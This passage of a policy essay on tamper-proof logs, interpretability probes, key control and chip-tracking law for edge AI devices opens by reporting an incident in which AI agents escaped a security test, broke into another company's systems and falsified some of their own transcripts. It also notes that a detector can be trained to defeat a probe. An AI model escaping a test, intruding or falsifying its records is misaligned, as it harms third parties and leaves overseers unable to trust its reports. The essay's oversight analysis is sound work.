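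The features may even lead to more use of interpretability, because they remove two common obstacles: missing evidence and doubt about whether the model under examination is the one that ran. In a data-centre case from July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents. METR, one of the investigating organisations, found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Better-protected logs might have made the falsification harder, and a preserved copy of the model would have given interpretability researchers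 something to examine.

Kashif and colleagues expect the benefit to be greatest at the edge. This is right insofar as records reduce the need for interpretability on the device. A robot limited to 10 W has enough power to record its decisions but not to explain them as it makes them. Someone still has to explain them elsewhere.

The robot could also use the two together. Henry argues that recording everything a model computes isn't feasible and suggests probes for specific concepts as a compromise. The robot could run a probe for "person ahead" on the detector's middle layers and log the result beside the final score. At 4 bytes per decision, this would add about 3.5 MB a day to the log. If the probe detected a person and the final score stayed below 0.5, the robot could slow down, and the investigator would later know roughly where in the network the mistake occurred.

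A maker can train a detector to defeat a probe. Henry cites experiments in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A robot maker controls its detector's training. The city could make evasion harder by waiting until the maker submits the finished detector, then building its own probe and keeping it secret.

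All of this depends on a working copy of the detector, which a hash can identify but can't recreate. If the maker has deleted release 12 by the time the case reaches court, the investigator will know which model the robot was running when it hit the man but will have no way to examine it. The copy has to include the compiled file, the original weights and enough software to run both. For a detector with a million weights, that is a few megabytes plus the software, so keeping a copy takes little storage. The city should require a copy of each release to be held by someone other than the maker or the delivery company before any robot loads it.

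## Who would control the keys, the logs and the limits?

The city has to decide who will hold that spare copy of the detector and who will control the robot's keys, logs and limits. The three hardware features create four powers: to issue device keys, to read logs, to change or lift a limit, and to revoke a device. Revoking a robot can mean that inspectors stop accepting its records while it keeps running, or that a remote command disables it.

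The table compares four possible holders of each power. Each cell gives a possible abuse, then a possible failure.

| Power | Manufacturer | Owner | Regulator | Group that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue device keys | Certifies a fake robot; goes out of business | Invents a second robot with a clean record; loses the keys | Impersonates a robot under investigation; can't keep up with production | Members collude; the factory waits for signatures |
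| Read logs | Sells the data or hides a defect; deletes logs when support ends | Withholds an incriminating log; never looks for faults | Watches people who did nothing wrong; lacks staff to read the logs | Members trade access; an urgent request waits |
| Change or lift a limit | Charges for a higher limit; never updates an old one | Lifts it to make more money; sets it wrongly | Favours one company; takes months to approve a safe change | Members bargain over unrelated matters; nobody can agree |
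| Revoke a device | Disables devices that a rival has repaired; revokes a whole model by mistake | Disowns a damaging record; keeps an unsafe robot running | Punishes a critic; stops a fleet over a false alarm | A majority shuts out a minority's devices; acts too late |

Some of these problems have already occurred or been alleged. In 2023, Polish security researchers reported that software in Newag trains disabled the trains after they had been in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied this. The retinal implant maker Second Sight ran into financial trouble in 2020 and stopped supporting implants that patients still had in their eyes.

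If each chip generates its own private key and the manufacturer signs only the public key, the manufacturer cannot copy the private key. It could still certify a laptop as a robot, which is another reason for the city to issue its own certificates after inspecting the robots.

The most powerful key is the one that signs firmware updates, because new firmware can change what the robot logs, who can read the logs and how much energy the robot may use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a data-centre chip could stop working unless it installs an update regularly, for example every three months. Whoever signs those updates would in effect hold most of the other powers too.

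### Sharing a key among several organisations

Suppose five organisations hold keys, and any three can approve a change to the robot's energy limit. If each is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 0.1% of requests fail, compared with 5% for a single holder. Anyone trying to misuse the keys would also have to corrupt three organisations instead of one. Requiring all five to approve would protect better against abuse but block about 23% of requests.

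Signing is the easy part of shared control. Ansari rates shared control of AI training runs as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled who the members should be and what happens when one doesn't respond. The members also need to be independent of one another. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and split the key for official access between two federal agencies. Critics saw little protection in dividing a key between two parts of the same government, and few people bought the phones.

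The number of signatures required can depend on the action. For example, one organisation might be able to lower a robot's limit for a day, while raising the limit or permanently disabling the robot would require signatures from three. An implant probably shouldn't have a remote off-switch. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible baseline rules, and a heart implant's basic pacing would be an obvious candidate.

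### Logs from homes, workplaces and bodies

Even a log of hashes and energy totals can reveal a lot about a household. Each question to the home camera described earlier adds about 20 J, so a week of hourly totals with nothing above idle suggests the family is away. At the delivery company, entries that record how quickly supervisors answered robots' requests for help also show when each supervisor left the screen.

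Records from inside the body are more sensitive still. In 2017, prosecutors in Ohio charged a man with arson partly because a cardiologist thought his pacemaker data didn't fit his account of escaping the fire. People who accept an implant for medical reasons may not expect it to provide evidence against them. House guests and pedestrians have even less say, because they didn't choose the device.

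An enclave could keep the log private and release only a compliance result, such as "this robot ran an approved detector throughout June". Petrie and colleagues describe similar claims for data centres, such as that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that privacy and monitoring may not conflict. An enclave could send every run of a model through safety filters and audit logging without anyone collecting users' conversations.

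Yes-or-no answers work well for routine checks if someone controls the questions. Each answer reveals little, but an official who could ask unlimited questions could find the minute when a patient's heart first raced on a particular day. The official would start by asking whether it happened before noon, then halve the remaining period with each new question. Eleven answers would be enough, because 2¹¹ is 2,048 and a day has 1,440 minutes. The enclave should therefore accept only a short, published list of questions and limit how often anyone can ask them.

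The household also has to trust the program that gives the answers. Gloria Z points out that attestation can show that a program is running unaltered, but not whether it protects personal data or keeps all of it. Someone has to read the source code to find that out, and the enclave can't protect data that the program sends elsewhere. Even after someone has read the code, attestation still relies on certificates from the hardware vendor. Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be that outsiders can't easily check that the chip matches its design.

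A compliance result isn't enough to establish what happened in an accident or to let an owner contest a false accusation, so somebody must be able to open the full log. A court could order the release of the robot's log for the few minutes around a collision, with the decryption key split between the city and an independent body. The owner should also have a readable copy. The EU's Data Act already gives users of connected products a general right to the data that their use generates.

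### The owner's case, and the safety regulator's reply

In 2002 Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called hardware that outsiders control "treacherous computing". He objected that people who buy a computer should decide what it does. A manufacturer or government that controls a device can use it to block repairs or lawful software, or to collect information about its owner, and the owner can't remove the part that allows this.

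In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let owners make their computers attest to software they weren't running. Attestation would still help the owner detect hackers, but outsiders couldn't use it to dictate the owner's choice of software. Owner override would defeat the purpose of attestation on the delivery robot, because the company could install any detector and still attest to the approved one.

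The safety regulator replies that ownership doesn't include a right to endanger other people. Hauliers own their lorries but may not switch off the speed limiters or tachographs. This argument is strong in the robot's case, since pedestrians bear the risk and the company has money at stake. It is weaker for a home camera that mostly affects the people who bought it, and weaker still for an implant, where the patient suffers most from a device error or a regulator's mistake.

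The argument also supports fixed limits better than remote control. Gloria Z gives the example of a robot that can lift only 5 kg or move only 10 centimetres a second. Nobody holds a key to such a limit, and the buyer knows about it from the start. An energy limit that an outsider can lower after the sale requires much more trust. At a minimum, owners should be able to see the rules in force, learn of every change and appeal each change to someone other than the body that made it.

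EU law leaves some of these choices to the owner. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires connected products to record security-related activity but to let users opt out. An opt-out is reasonable for a doorbell but would make the robot's accident log useless.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, raises many of the same questions, though it concerns location checks on data-centre chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 to detect smuggling of high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, especially to China, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025.

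Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Its main provisions are:

- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule for reporting chips that fail this check, including any evidence of tampering.
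- It has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and may then require them within another two.
- It may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or something physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site also qualify. Rehman, a blogger without legal experience, objects that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled audit and that the deadlines are too long. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. None of the quoted provisions requires a chip to stop working.

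The bill is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and it includes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed details since March. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

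### Can the chip makers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill. Foster recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

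A supporter's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but it fits other statements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100 chips. Trade associations want proof at "global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect. The campaigners reply that nobody can obtain that proof without deploying the checks.

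The most careful assessment comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which judged methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Tavenner's interview with one of the CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, appeared in October 2026.

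The CSET team also simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. But Feldgoise said ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. The assessment supports using ping-based checks to find suspicious chips, a more modest aim than proving where every chip is.

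### Backdoors and kill switches

A chip that reports to one government may be hard to sell in other countries. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them.

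A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a built-in control would help hackers and hostile governments, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the customer manages, like a service for finding a lost phone.

The security argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. An attacker who stole the key to a kill switch could shut down whole data centres. A stolen location-checking key might let smugglers hide chips, but it wouldn't let them shut down anyone else's. A location check also needn't disclose much. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let the owner prove that a chip isn't in China.

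There is some reason to worry that tracking will lead to remote control. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Newsroom America says that Foster now intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in the new year. US authorities have also secretly put trackers in some chip shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This makes official assurances harder for foreign buyers to believe.

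### What carries over to cheap edge chips

The political problem carries over almost entirely to edge devices. A city in Brazil may not want a company in California or a ministry in Beijing to be able to disable its robots. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement, since many states would reject a single point of geopolitical leverage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) suggests that regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur check attestations. It also suggests restricting a chip that misses a compliance check instead of shutting it down immediately, which suits robots with poor connections.

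The bill's flexibility about methods would be useful for edge devices too. A law could specify what a log has to prove and leave the manufacturer to choose the enclave. It could also copy the duty to report tampering, though a household that drops its camera should not automatically have the same duty as a delivery company.

Location checks designed for data-centre chips work poorly for edge devices. A result accurate to hundreds of kilometres can help to show which country a chip is in, but the city needs to know which pavement the robot was on. Location data is also more personal at the edge, because tracking an implant means tracking the patient.

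The US government's leverage over the few designers of AI accelerators doesn't extend to edge chips either. Many firms make chips for cameras, toys and appliances, often in older factories, and a device maker that disliked one country's rules could buy its chips elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues expect their proposal to work only for the most compute-intensive AI, partly because determined people will always find some chips without the feature.

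### How long would it take?

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that meters for counting computation on AI accelerators would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the chips would then need another 4 years to spread widely enough. That is five and a half to eight years in total, so if work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

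Audit logs on edge devices could take less time to develop than energy limits. Many processors already contain an enclave, and EmLog and OmniLog ran on ordinary boards, so some products may need only new software. An energy limit with its own protected counter would take longer, unless the manufacturer puts a separate meter next to the battery.

The time to spread depends on how long people keep their devices. If sales are steady and every new device has the feature, then

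share of devices with the feature = years since the change ÷ device lifetime

After four years, the feature would be in all delivery robots that last four years, but in only a quarter of cars that last 16 years. Medical devices could also need new safety approval before the rollout begins. A city that needs reliable logs from every device on its streets would therefore have to deal with older devices separately, for example by requiring an add-on recorder or refusing to renew their permits.

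### Routes to adoption

Procurement is probably the quickest way to start, because a city that hires 200 robots can require enclave logs in its next contract without waiting for a national law. Petrie and colleagues recommend similar requirements for chips used in high-security government work. However, manufacturers may not redesign a cheap chip for one small customer, and public contracts don't cover most home cameras.

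Buyers also need standards to cite in their specifications. Petrie and colleagues identify the lack of suitable standards, such as for tamper protection on AI chips, as a common bottleneck. Voluntary standards can fill that gap and let several cities ask for the same product. On their own, however, they tend to attract companies that already behave well, because companies inclined to falsify logs have less reason to buy hardware that would expose the falsification.

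Insurance gives companies a financial reason to adopt logs. Some British car insurers already offer cheaper policies to young drivers who accept a black box, and a robot's log could be used to settle who pays for a collision. The insurer would then want to read the log, possibly to raise the price or reject a claim. Insurance also does little about harms that nobody can successfully sue over.

Liability law could strengthen that incentive. A new EU directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer with a trustworthy log would be in a better position than one with an editable text file. But the directive doesn't require an enclave, and a company might prefer to record little so that it has little to disclose.

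**Product safety law** is the only one of these routes that reaches every manufacturer in a market, including those that customers and insurers never question. But it is slow, and a mistake in the rules would affect every product. Legislators could add protection against tampering to the EU's existing logging duties. The sensible order is to test a standard through public contracts, correct it, and then make it compulsory where a device can seriously harm people other than its owner.

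Energy limits are less likely than logs to be adopted through any of the four routes. A log can help an honest company win a dispute, but a limit mainly prevents the company from using hardware it has paid for. Few companies would accept a limit voluntarily, so a regulator would need to identify a specific harm that the limit would prevent, such as round-the-clock surveillance by cheap cameras.
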